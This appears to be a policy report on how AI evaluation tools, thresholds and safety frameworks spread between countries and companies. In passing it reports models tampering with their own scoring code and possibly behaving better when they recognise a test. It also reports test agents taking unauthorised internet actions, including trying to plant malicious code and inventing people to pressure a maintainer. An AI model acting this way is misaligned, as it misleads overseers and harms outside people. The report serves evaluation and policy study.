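The term "SI" in the draft's title makes influence easier to trace because it comes from the presidential order on "Super Intelligence". British officials have not adopted it. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI used the American center's new name but otherwise kept writing "AI". A foreign guide to "SI-driven uplift" would almost certainly have taken the phrase from the United States. However, the Network seems more likely to adopt NIST's methods and drop the term, as it did with performance optimisation.

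### Inspect and Moonshot

UK AISI released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. Testers can use it to send the same tasks to models from different developers, give a model tools, and run the model's code in a sandbox, isolated from other systems. Inspect records each step, so testers can check whether a model solved a problem or exploited a flaw in the test. AISI later added Inspect Evals, a set of ready-made tests that it developed with the British group Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute.

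There is public evidence that several organisations outside Britain have used Inspect. In January 2025 the US institute published an Inspect version of AgentDojo, a test of whether attackers can hijack AI agents. The Vector Institute used Inspect that year to compare 11 models on 16 benchmarks. METR, a Californian non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, replaced its own software, Vivaria, with Inspect and published new estimates in January 2026. Google DeepMind has contributed some of its tests for dangerous capabilities to Inspect Evals, but the laboratory is based in London, so this is not a clear case of spread abroad.

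METR's move is especially good evidence because METR already had a working alternative and chose to do the work of switching. But it adopted only the software and still chooses its own tasks.

Moonshot came out about three weeks after Inspect. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA set up, designed it mainly for companies testing applications such as customer service chatbots. It has a web interface as well as programming tools, and combines benchmarks with red teaming. Its ready-made tests are called recipes, and collections of them cookbooks. A company with no specialist evaluation team would probably find Moonshot easier to start with, while a safety institute building a complicated test for agents would have more reason to choose Inspect.

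The Network names both packages as examples without ranking them. This is a useful endorsement for Moonshot, but there is less public evidence that foreign institutes use it routinely than there is for Inspect. Inspect's three-week lead can hardly explain the difference. A better explanation is that Inspect suits the work METR and the safety institutes do, and that other testers kept adding to it. The two packages also have partly different users, so one could succeed without displacing the other.

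### The joint tests

The Network's members have also run tests together. They held three exercises between November 2024 and July 2025:

| | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Leaders | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore | Singapore for leaks and fraud; UK for cybersecurity |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Several models working as agents |
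| Subject | General knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages | Safeguards against five kinds of harm, in ten languages | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks |

The second exercise was the largest test of languages. The participants tested more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, according to their report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Both people and a language model graded the replies.

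The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The automated grader's performance also varied, and human and automated graders disagreed on some replies. If a model first refuses to help with a fraud but then explains how to commit it, a grader looking for a refusal might pass the reply, while one looking for harmful information would fail it. The participants concluded that future tests needed clearer instructions for human graders, more careful checks of the automated grader, and translations that suited local culture.

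These disagreements matter for any future system of mutual recognition. Safety institutes that disagree about whether a reply is safe may first have to agree on what "safe" means, a problem metrology institutes don't face when they compare gauge blocks. Participants in the third exercise focused on such problems of method and treated the models' scores as secondary.

The exercises are good evidence that institutes in different countries can follow a shared protocol, but weaker evidence that practices spread abroad, because the participants helped design the tests and each exercise happened once. Singapore led a test that institutes from much larger countries then carried out, which fits Büthe and Mattli's argument that taking part early can bring influence without a large market. The United States helped lead the first exercise but does not appear in the published lists of participants for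 the other two.

### From company policies to law

Private companies were the first to set out what should happen after a worrying test result. In September 2023 Anthropic, an American AI developer, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which divided models into AI Safety Levels loosely based on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities during training, including each time the effective amount of computing had grown fourfold. If a model reached the next level, Anthropic would have to put stronger protections in place before training the model further or releasing it.

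Anthropic credited ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, with helping to develop the idea. Two of Anthropic's rivals soon published their own policies. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

The British government had adopted the idea even sooner. In October 2023, about five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, it published a guide to emerging safety processes for AI companies, which listed "responsible capability scaling" first. The similar name makes direct influence much more likely, although several companies might have thought of testing for dangerous capabilities independently. Nobody could yet have known whether the policy worked, so this looks like emulation or the influence of shared advisers rather than learning from results.

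At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without further protection, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies included Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China.

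Some foreign companies have written frontier AI safety policies. METR's review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found twelve companies with published policies, including Naver, G42 and Canada's Cohere. The foreign policies count as use of the practice abroad, although a published policy is only weak evidence of what a company does when a test goes badly. Several companies that had signed the Seoul commitments were not among the twelve.

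The EU gave the practice more legal weight. Under the safety chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, developers of the most advanced models write a framework and define tiers of risk based largely on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. Developers then test the model and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code requires them to consider four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

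The EU Code's approach closely resembles the company policies, and AI companies commented on the drafts, so the EU's drafters are very unlikely to have invented it independently. It is harder to say how much came from Anthropic, because by then the drafters could have learned the same approach from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the Seoul commitments. They did not use Anthropic's numbered safety levels, and they added duties such as reporting on each model to the EU's AI Office and, in many cases, bringing in independent evaluators. Many large developers signed the Code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

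California followed in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than a set amount of computing. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must explain how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. The legislature explicitly linked the law to company policies, describing the publication of such frameworks in its findings as an existing industry practice.

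California's SB 53 shows how a voluntary practice can become law at home after foreign governments have taken it up. It is not evidence of spread abroad, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all based in California. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat companies that had signed the EU Code as complying with the state's rules. Under that proposal, California might have accepted the European version of an idea that began with a Californian company.

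The companies that moved first gained from this because they had already written frameworks, while rivals without them faced a new expense. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed and pointed out that it would require developers to do things Anthropic already did. The exporters Vogel described had a similar reason to favour strict rules at home.

However, Anthropic's specific thresholds and tests did not become the common standard. The EU and California require capability thresholds but leave companies considerable freedom in choosing them. Two developers could therefore get the same result on the same biology test, but only one might have to strengthen its safeguards.

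## Are any AI evaluation practices becoming hard to change?

Thresholds written into law are proving the hardest part of an AI evaluation standard to change. Test items are the easiest, because the best models now solve some of them the first time they are used. Switching away from shared software would take a lot of work, but there is little sign yet that anyone wants to. Definitions and methods have lasted mainly because people still find them useful, rather than because of lock-in.

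### The threshold that outlived its order

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report to the government on any AI model they trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. No publicly known model had used that many. The threshold was to apply only until the Commerce Secretary set out better technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any replacement took effect.

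The 10²⁶ threshold outlasted the federal order. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes how the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of American export rules, used 10²⁶ operations to identify the models it controlled. The Trump administration dropped those rules too. But in September 2025 California's SB 53 made 10²⁶ the line above which a model counts as a frontier model, and New York's RAISE Act used the same figure. The state legislatures almost certainly took the figure from the federal order, since 10²⁵ would have been just as round a number.

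The EU has kept its own threshold of 10²⁵. On paper this is easier to change, because the European Commission can amend it without new legislation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. In California, a state department will recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can enact them.

Legislators now have a good reason to reconsider the compute threshold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. One reply to the post suggested that Anthropic's strongest models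 were probably above 10²⁶. Still, a model below that threshold is not a frontier model under the California law, however capable it is.

Anthropic called a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering it to 10²⁵ for large developers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, and that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. McCandlish expects the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

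A lower threshold might not stay useful for long either. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations to produce in late 2023 would take 216 (6³) times fewer three years later, or about 5 × 10²³. Cutting the threshold to a tenth would offset only about 15 months of progress. The estimate is rough, and extending it over three years makes it rougher, but it would have to be very wrong for a fixed threshold to correspond to the same level of ability for a decade.

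Forecasters used to worry more that a fixed threshold would catch too many models. Kumar and Manning estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI, a research group, concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. A fixed threshold can catch many ordinary models that took a lot of computing and at the same time miss a few excellent ones that took less.

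*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using compute thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer evaluation, and urged regulators to update them and add other measures. Missing a dangerous model seems worse than picking out a harmless one, because the dangerous model may never be evaluated, whereas the harmless one just wastes some evaluation time.

This comes close to lock-in, but the critics have not agreed on a replacement for 10²⁶. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that rely partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan likes loss as a research tool but points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. For now, 10²⁶ may stay in law mostly because legislators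 have no obvious alternative.

### Tests beaten on the first attempt

UK AISI measures hacking skill with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. It deliberately built a way into its first ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. No model had finished it before April 2026.

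| Range | First model to finish it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts, then 6 of 10 for a newer version in May |
| Cooling Tower | The newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, announced December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs and 12 of 12 |

The May results come from AISI's announcement, which Shah (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. For Zero Energy, AISI added stronger security controls and planted no route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls it the institute's hardest range to date. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range and expected it to stay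 challenging for some time, but both Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it.

The result overstates what an attacker could do with the public models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. A corrected version might remain unsolved a little longer. AISI plans to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside.

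Zero Energy still separates the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July and which failed every attempt. The median cost of a successful run also fell from $429 for GPT-6 Astra to $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a difference that the success rate cannot show. Testers can still learn something from a saturated test by measuring cost or time, but a regulator who wants to know the limits of a model's ability needs a harder test.

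Shorter tests have had the same problem. AISI also uses hacking puzzles in which a model must find a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Ho and colleagues say that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months.

Testers might keep using an old benchmark because a new one would break their record of past scores. Ho and colleagues offer a way to connect old and new scores by putting models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. In a simplified version, a model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability, 88% on a test 2 units easier, and 12% on one 2 units harder. Suppose an old model scores 50% on the old test, and a new model scores 88% on the old test and 50% on the new one. The new test is therefore 2 units harder than the old one, so testers can estimate that the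 old model would score about 12% on it, even if they can no longer run that model. The method needs some models that have taken both tests, and it assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. Where those conditions hold, testers can replace test items with much less disruption to their record of past scores.

Some test items produce misleading scores long before they saturate. METR reported in 2025 that models had tampered with the code meant to score them. A model could also recognise a test and behave better during it, as Volkswagen's software did in emissions tests, and writing new questions won't help if they look as artificial as the old ones. Sometimes the answer key is wrong. Princeton University researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer service benchmark and found that almost every AI agent then scored better at predicting its own failures.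 Testers should correct such errors, but each correction makes older scores a little less comparable with new ones.

### Testing on data nobody has seen

On 24 July, NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), an attempt to keep test items out of training data (NIST, 2026). A data provider, such as a laboratory with unpublished measurements, gives NIST an original dataset and a task to perform on it. A developer submits a model, and NIST runs it in a closed environment. NIST then publishes the model's score with a measure of uncertainty, but doesn't release the data. The data provider learns how well models do on its own problem, and the developer learns how its model compares with others on data that none of them trained on.

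AITE began with three tests and results from a single model. The tests use data on quantum dots, genomes and events in video, so they have little to do with the dangers that safety institutes study. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests, but has set no dates because the timing depends on its capacity and on who takes part. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting results on these few tasks to carry over to new ones.

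Hiding the data stops a model from memorising the answers, but it does not make the questions hard. Zero Energy, for example, was new to the models that solved it.

If AITE grows as planned, it could become harder to replace than public benchmarks, which anybody can copy and improve. A developer who wanted a score comparable with hundreds of earlier AITE results would have to go to NIST, and a rival institute would have to persuade each data provider to hand over its data again.

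### What it would cost to leave Inspect

An institute that uses shared testing software builds up tests written for it, staff who know it and logs in its format, all of which make it harder to switch. In an invented example, an institute has 100 tests in Inspect that each take three days to convert and check, and 20 staff who each need five days' training on a new package. Switching would take 400 working days, or nearly two years of one person's time. A newcomer with five tests and two staff would need 25 days.

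AI coding agents can probably do much of the conversion, so checking the converted tests may take more work than converting them. Two versions of the same test can differ in small ways, such as their time limits, and someone has to find out whether a changed score comes from the model or from the new software. The logs are less of an obstacle, because an institute can keep an old copy of Inspect to read them.

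METR gave up its own software for Inspect, which shows that switching is possible. The move also suggests that leaving Inspect could get harder as more organisations join, because each one adds tests that the others would lose by leaving. But no safety institute seems to have said publicly that it wants to leave, so this is not yet evidence of lock-in.

The dependency on the AI model that marks the answers, known as the judge, may be more fragile. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and other American civil society groups describe an evaluation of whether language models steer homebuyers by race. The alliance found that the judge's developer could withdraw it at any time, which would break the whole evaluation, and recommended preparing a replacement in advance. Switching is easier if testers have kept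 the original replies, because they can have a new judge mark them all again and see how much the scores change.

### Formal standards are slower than the models

Formal standards bodies have so far given AI testers more definitions than tests. The draft of NIST AI 800-2 adapts its definition of robustness from a 2022 ISO/IEC document, which also supplied NIST's definition of reliability. These definitions have lasted through several generations of models, but they don't lock anyone in, because a tester who prefers another term can add a line defining it.

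Formal standards on testing itself are taking much longer. ISO and IEC published a specification in 2022 on measuring how well machine-learning systems sort things into categories, and have been working on a broader series about AI testing. The EU's AI Act relies on standards to spell out what high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must do. In May 2023, six months before AISI started work, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In June 2026, Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* still called them "yet to be detailed".

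AI models change faster than standards. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, could not solve Zero Energy at all, but GPT-6.2 Astra never failed it in OpenAI's safety report that November, about four months later. A standard that takes three years to write would span nine such intervals. If it named particular test items, they would probably be out of date before the first ballot.

A finished standard may also be hard to reopen. Hennessy and Mügge observe that legislators like standards partly because they are easier to update than laws. But the two also found that the Commission has been unusually involved in the working groups' discussions of AI, especially on fundamental rights. If participants had to settle a political argument to agree on a text, few will be eager to start again when the technology changes. This is less of a problem for the most advanced general-purpose models, because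 their developers can use the EU's Code of Practice instead.

NIST has tried to shorten the process by preparing the text beforehand. In March 2025 it announced a pilot of "zero drafts", with AI testing as one of the first two topics. NIST publishes an outline, invites public comments, uses them to write and revise a full draft, and then submits the draft to a private-sector standards body as a proposal. It took comments on the testing outline until 12 September 2025. NIST (2025) described the planned document as an overarching framework to go with ISO/IEC's standards, so it will probably not lock in particular tests.

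A zero draft saves time at the start by giving the committee a text to work from. It cannot shorten the vote or stop other countries from objecting to an American text. But it gives the United States the advantage Britain had with BS 7799, that of writing the text that others amend.

### Is it too early to standardise?

The simplest argument for waiting is that models are improving quickly. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, pointed out in July that benchmarks for hacking were not keeping up with the models just as a US deadline for new testing standards approached. Even the draft of AI 800-2 says that "the science of AI measurement is rapidly developing".

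Commenters on that draft also argue that an early standard can direct attention to the wrong thing. The Princeton researchers want testers to measure not only accuracy but also whether an agent gives the same result twice, handles reworded requests, predicts when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious damage when it does. NFHA warned that evaluation frameworks often become targets for developers to optimise. If a standard leaves out racial discrimination, developers may then put less effort into preventing it than they would have without a standard.

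However, both groups wanted NIST to add to the draft, and neither asked it to wait. Princeton called the draft's three-stage structure a solid foundation, and NFHA strongly supported the effort to make evaluations consistent. Their comments are evidence that the first version is incomplete, which is a reason to revise it soon, but they are only weak evidence that publishing it was a mistake.

NIST's later draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026), sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments rather than prescribing a single test. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) An organisation starts from what it wants to know and chooses a set of "events" and tools. These produce data on "blocks", which correspond to the concepts it wants to measure. A hospital that uses AI to summarise patient records,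 for example, might include an event in which doctors look for omissions. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with "one-size-fits-all tests". NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October.

A method this flexible should go out of date slowly, but two hospitals could follow all four stages correctly and still get results that nobody can compare. That loses much of the benefit of sharing a standard. It also leaves little to lock in, because the organisations would have little in common beyond the steps they followed.

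Statistical method is a better example of guidance that can last and still make results comparable. NIST AI 800-3, which NIST's *New Report* introduced in February 2026, separates two measures that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a particular test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. If a model always answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly, its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with no uncertainty. Its generalised accuracy is about 80%, with a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points, because it might have scored higher or lower on another 100 questions.

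NIST illustrated the method with 22 language models and three existing benchmarks. Those benchmarks will stop being useful, if they haven't already, but the distinction will apply equally to their replacements. It also makes benchmarks easier to replace, because two institutes with different private questions can compare estimates of generalised accuracy if both drew their questions from the same population.

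Evaluation methods do become outdated, though, as models take on longer tasks. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times, which is easy for a short question. If an agent needs a week and a large computing budget for each run, a small institute might not be able to afford five, and testers would need another way to find out whether the first success was luck.

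## What could displace the early AI evaluation practices?

No rival has yet taken many users away from the early AI evaluation practices. But the two institutes that wrote most of them had a difficult 2026, when CAISI stopped publishing its assessments of AI models and AISI briefly lost early access to new American models. European regulators can now override voluntary thresholds, though they have less reason to replace the software or protocols. China's standards have no obvious following abroad, and several of the other rivals use the early practices themselves.

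### Trouble at the American center

If one specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, CAISSI's $10 million a year would cover only 40 people, with nothing left for computing.

The center has also struggled to keep a director. According to ABC News, the administration hired one in April and fired him within days. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) relays a report that officials pushed out this director, Collin Burns, because the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

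In June the Trump administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Members of Congress were asking for an explanation by August. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the center may now soften its findings to suit the technology industry.

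The halt covers results, and NIST has continued to publish methods, including its November draft on human uplift. A foreign tester can judge a protocol by reading it, regardless of who oversees the center, but has to take a test result on trust. Doubts about the center's independence should therefore harm mutual recognition of test results more than the spread of its methods.

But other people also use results to find out whether a method works. If CAISI tests a model and publishes nothing, an institute in Tokyo that tests the same model cannot compare scores. Foreign governments can still copy the American guides out of respect for NIST, but they will have fewer results to learn from.

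There are some signs that the center could recover. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would put the center into law and authorise its funding. A House committee approved the bill in June. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money, and some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might help it get more. NIST is much larger and can keep drafting guides even if the center shrinks. But someone still has to read the comments on those drafts and revise them, and a first mover that stops revising is easy to overtake in this field.

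### The framework nobody can read

The United States also has a newer, unpublished way of testing models. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing agencies to develop voluntary tests of whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that officials finished the testing framework by the order's deadline.

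The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the order is meant to work. National security agencies measure a model's hacking ability with classified benchmarks. If the model meets a classified threshold, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to any "trusted partners", which are organisations, such as critical infrastructure operators, that get it early. The director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

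In September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework. The non-profit Protect Democracy had already sued over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

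An unpublished framework can hardly spread the way the NIST drafts have. The United States could share it privately with allies, but outsiders would not be able to tell. Developers whose models are tested will learn roughly what the government looks for, and might run similar tests on models they sell elsewhere. In both cases, those copying the framework would know only what someone chose to tell them. Foreign governments may also distrust a method they cannot inspect, as some ISO members did with WAPI.

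Hiding the test items makes sense because developers could train on them, but that reason applies less to the protocol. Without revealing any tasks, the government could say how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and who marks the result. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed smaller changes. It wants government-funded research centers to check the standard independently and NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

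The secret framework could still displace NIST's published guides inside the United States. A developer with limited time will probably prepare first for the tests that determine who can have its model and when. NIST's guides might have more influence on testing in South Korea or Canada than on American cyber testing. But the framework covers only hacking, so it gives developers no reason to drop other methods for testing biological risks.

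### Seventeen days without new models

AISI's problem was getting access to models. In March 2025 its director said that developers shared unreleased models, though no law required it, because they wanted to know about dangers in their software (Hersey (2025), in *Don’t expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). That motive turned out to influence developers less than a request from their own government.

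On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, and that it could ask this because the developers were American companies. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

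The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again give Britain early access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, counting from the Politico report. AISI's testing was disrupted for somewhat longer, because it had already missed Mythos 5.1 by then. AISI's December results for OpenAI's two Astra models suggest that cooperation has resumed.

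This was one of several American interventions in 2026. In June an export control directive effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, but the government lifted the directive before the month ended. In July *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as choosing which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

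AISI had the advantages that usually help a first mover. It started early, had more money than any comparable body and had produced tools that people abroad already used, but none of this gave it a right to see a model. AISI can find problems but cannot punish anyone, so it has only part of what Newman and Posner call regulatory capacity. Parliament could grant it legal powers, but a developer might then receive opposite instructions from the British and American governments.

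A 17-day gap in access does little damage to a testing method, but a long one could do a lot. In about four months, OpenAI's models went from never solving AISI's hardest cyber range to solving it every time. An institute without access for that long would have kept designing tests for much weaker models. It could buy access after release, but the public versions have safeguards that block many hacking tasks, so its scores would understate what the models can do.

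AISI's software is much less exposed, since Inspect also works with downloadable models and with models anyone can pay to use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national safety institutes already use it. In July AISI added an *Engineering Playbook*, which describes the five layers of its testing system and links to the open-source code. Readers can use one layer or follow all five as a plan for what AISI calls "building their own AISI". A government that did so would not depend on AISI having early access to models.

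### What European law could override

Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and can require the developer to provide access. It can also order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

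These powers won't necessarily displace the early practices. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but doesn't name any. A developer could reasonably cite the Network's guidance, which the EU helped to write as a member. Experts working for the Commission may well already use Inspect.

The law matters more where testers disagree. Suppose a developer allows its model one attempt at each task, and the Commission's experts allow five and get a much higher score. If the Commission then demands stronger safeguards because of that score, other developers will start allowing five attempts too, whatever a voluntary guide recommends. One such decision could change the usual protocol faster than several rounds of guidance.

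Thresholds are the part of early practice most vulnerable to displacement. The Network has agreed on ways to run a test but not on which results should cause concern, and the EU's Code of Practice leaves developers to define their own risk tiers. When the Commission first rejects a developer's tier as too lenient, it will set a rough European threshold. That would replace the developer's threshold, but the underlying test would remain.

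Four months is too short for much of this to have happened. The Commission may also find it easier to ask for documents than to run difficult tests, and it would then have little influence on methods. Developers could limit any Brussels effect by changing only what they sell in Europe.

California's rules also matter because many of the leading developers are based there. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the state's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world. But the law makes companies publish and follow their own frameworks, so it supports existing company policies more than it competes with them.

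### China's standards

China has gone further than Britain or the United States in writing pass marks into its standards. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* in February 2024, and a national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document tells providers to build banks of test questions and sets these limits:

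| What the provider tests | Questions in the bank | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | At least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The last two rows work together. A model that refused everything would pass the second test and fail the third.

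Chinese providers have a strong reason to comply with the standard, because they need a security assessment before they can register a public chatbot with the authorities. Foreign governments have much less reason to copy it, because the first group of its 31 risks concerns breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The test has one government's policy built into it, which is a stronger form of the Orange Book's problem. Another country could keep the three pass marks and replace the questions, but no foreign government appears to have done so.

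China also has evaluators who study the same dangers as safety institutes. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. These are similar to the capability thresholds in American company policies, which were nearly two years old by then. If one country influenced the other, it was probably the United States that influenced China.

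Chinese evaluation software could also spread abroad. Shanghai AI Laboratory's OpenCompass is an open-source testing package, so foreign laboratories can use it without government approval. China can also submit drafts to ISO and IEC, and its exclusion from the Network gives it a reason to prefer those bodies. WAPI, China's wireless standard, failed at ISO, but it required other countries to give up compatible equipment, which adopting a second AI test would not require.

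### Germany's new institute

Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI Security Institute (DE-AISI). Wählisch (2026) writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the institute will study the abilities and risks of advanced models and work with other countries towards common standards. In September, four cities were still competing to host it.

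Its mandate is also unsettled. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants it to concentrate on threats from frontier models to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence favor a wider remit that includes privacy and the use of AI in employment and health care. If the mandate is narrow, the institute would do much the same work as AISI and could use most of AISI's tools. A wider remit would require tests that neither AISI nor CAISSI has concentrated on, and Germany could become a first mover in those.

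DE-AISI will be an unusually good test of whether the early practices attract users on their merits. It has no old tests to convert and no staff to retrain, so lock-in cannot explain its choice. Germany is not a member of the Network in its own right, although the EU is, so if DE-AISI picks Inspect and the Network's protocol, that will be better evidence of spread than another statement by existing members. Germany has made the opposite choice in the past, as one of the countries that drafted their own computer security criteria before helping to write ITSEC.

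AISI's mistakes may affect whether a country adopts its protocol. In July, agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure a maintainer. AISI had given the agents internet access and was not actively monitoring them. It disclosed the incident and paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened its security (AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). Wählisch wants Germany to have strict controls from the start. A country that wants such controls could use AISI's revised procedure, so the incident may change AISI's protocol without driving countries away from it.

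### Private testers and industry groups

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also see growing competition for AISI from American non-profits. METR is the obvious example, though it competes with AISI in only some parts of testing. It designs its own tasks but runs them in Inspect, AISI's software. METR also made it common to measure progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) used a similar measure for hacking. METR's methods could therefore displace AISI's test items while increasing the number of people who use AISI's software.

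METR also tracks what companies promise. The latest edition of its comparison of company policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), added references to the EU Code and SB 53. Private researchers evidently think companies now need to read their own policies alongside the law.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that also includes academics, is a more direct competitor for ordinary chatbots. It launched a safety benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. The test has 12 categories of hazard, and MLCommons keeps about half of its 24,000 prompts private. It grades a model mainly by comparing its rate of unsafe replies with that of a reference system built from openly available models:

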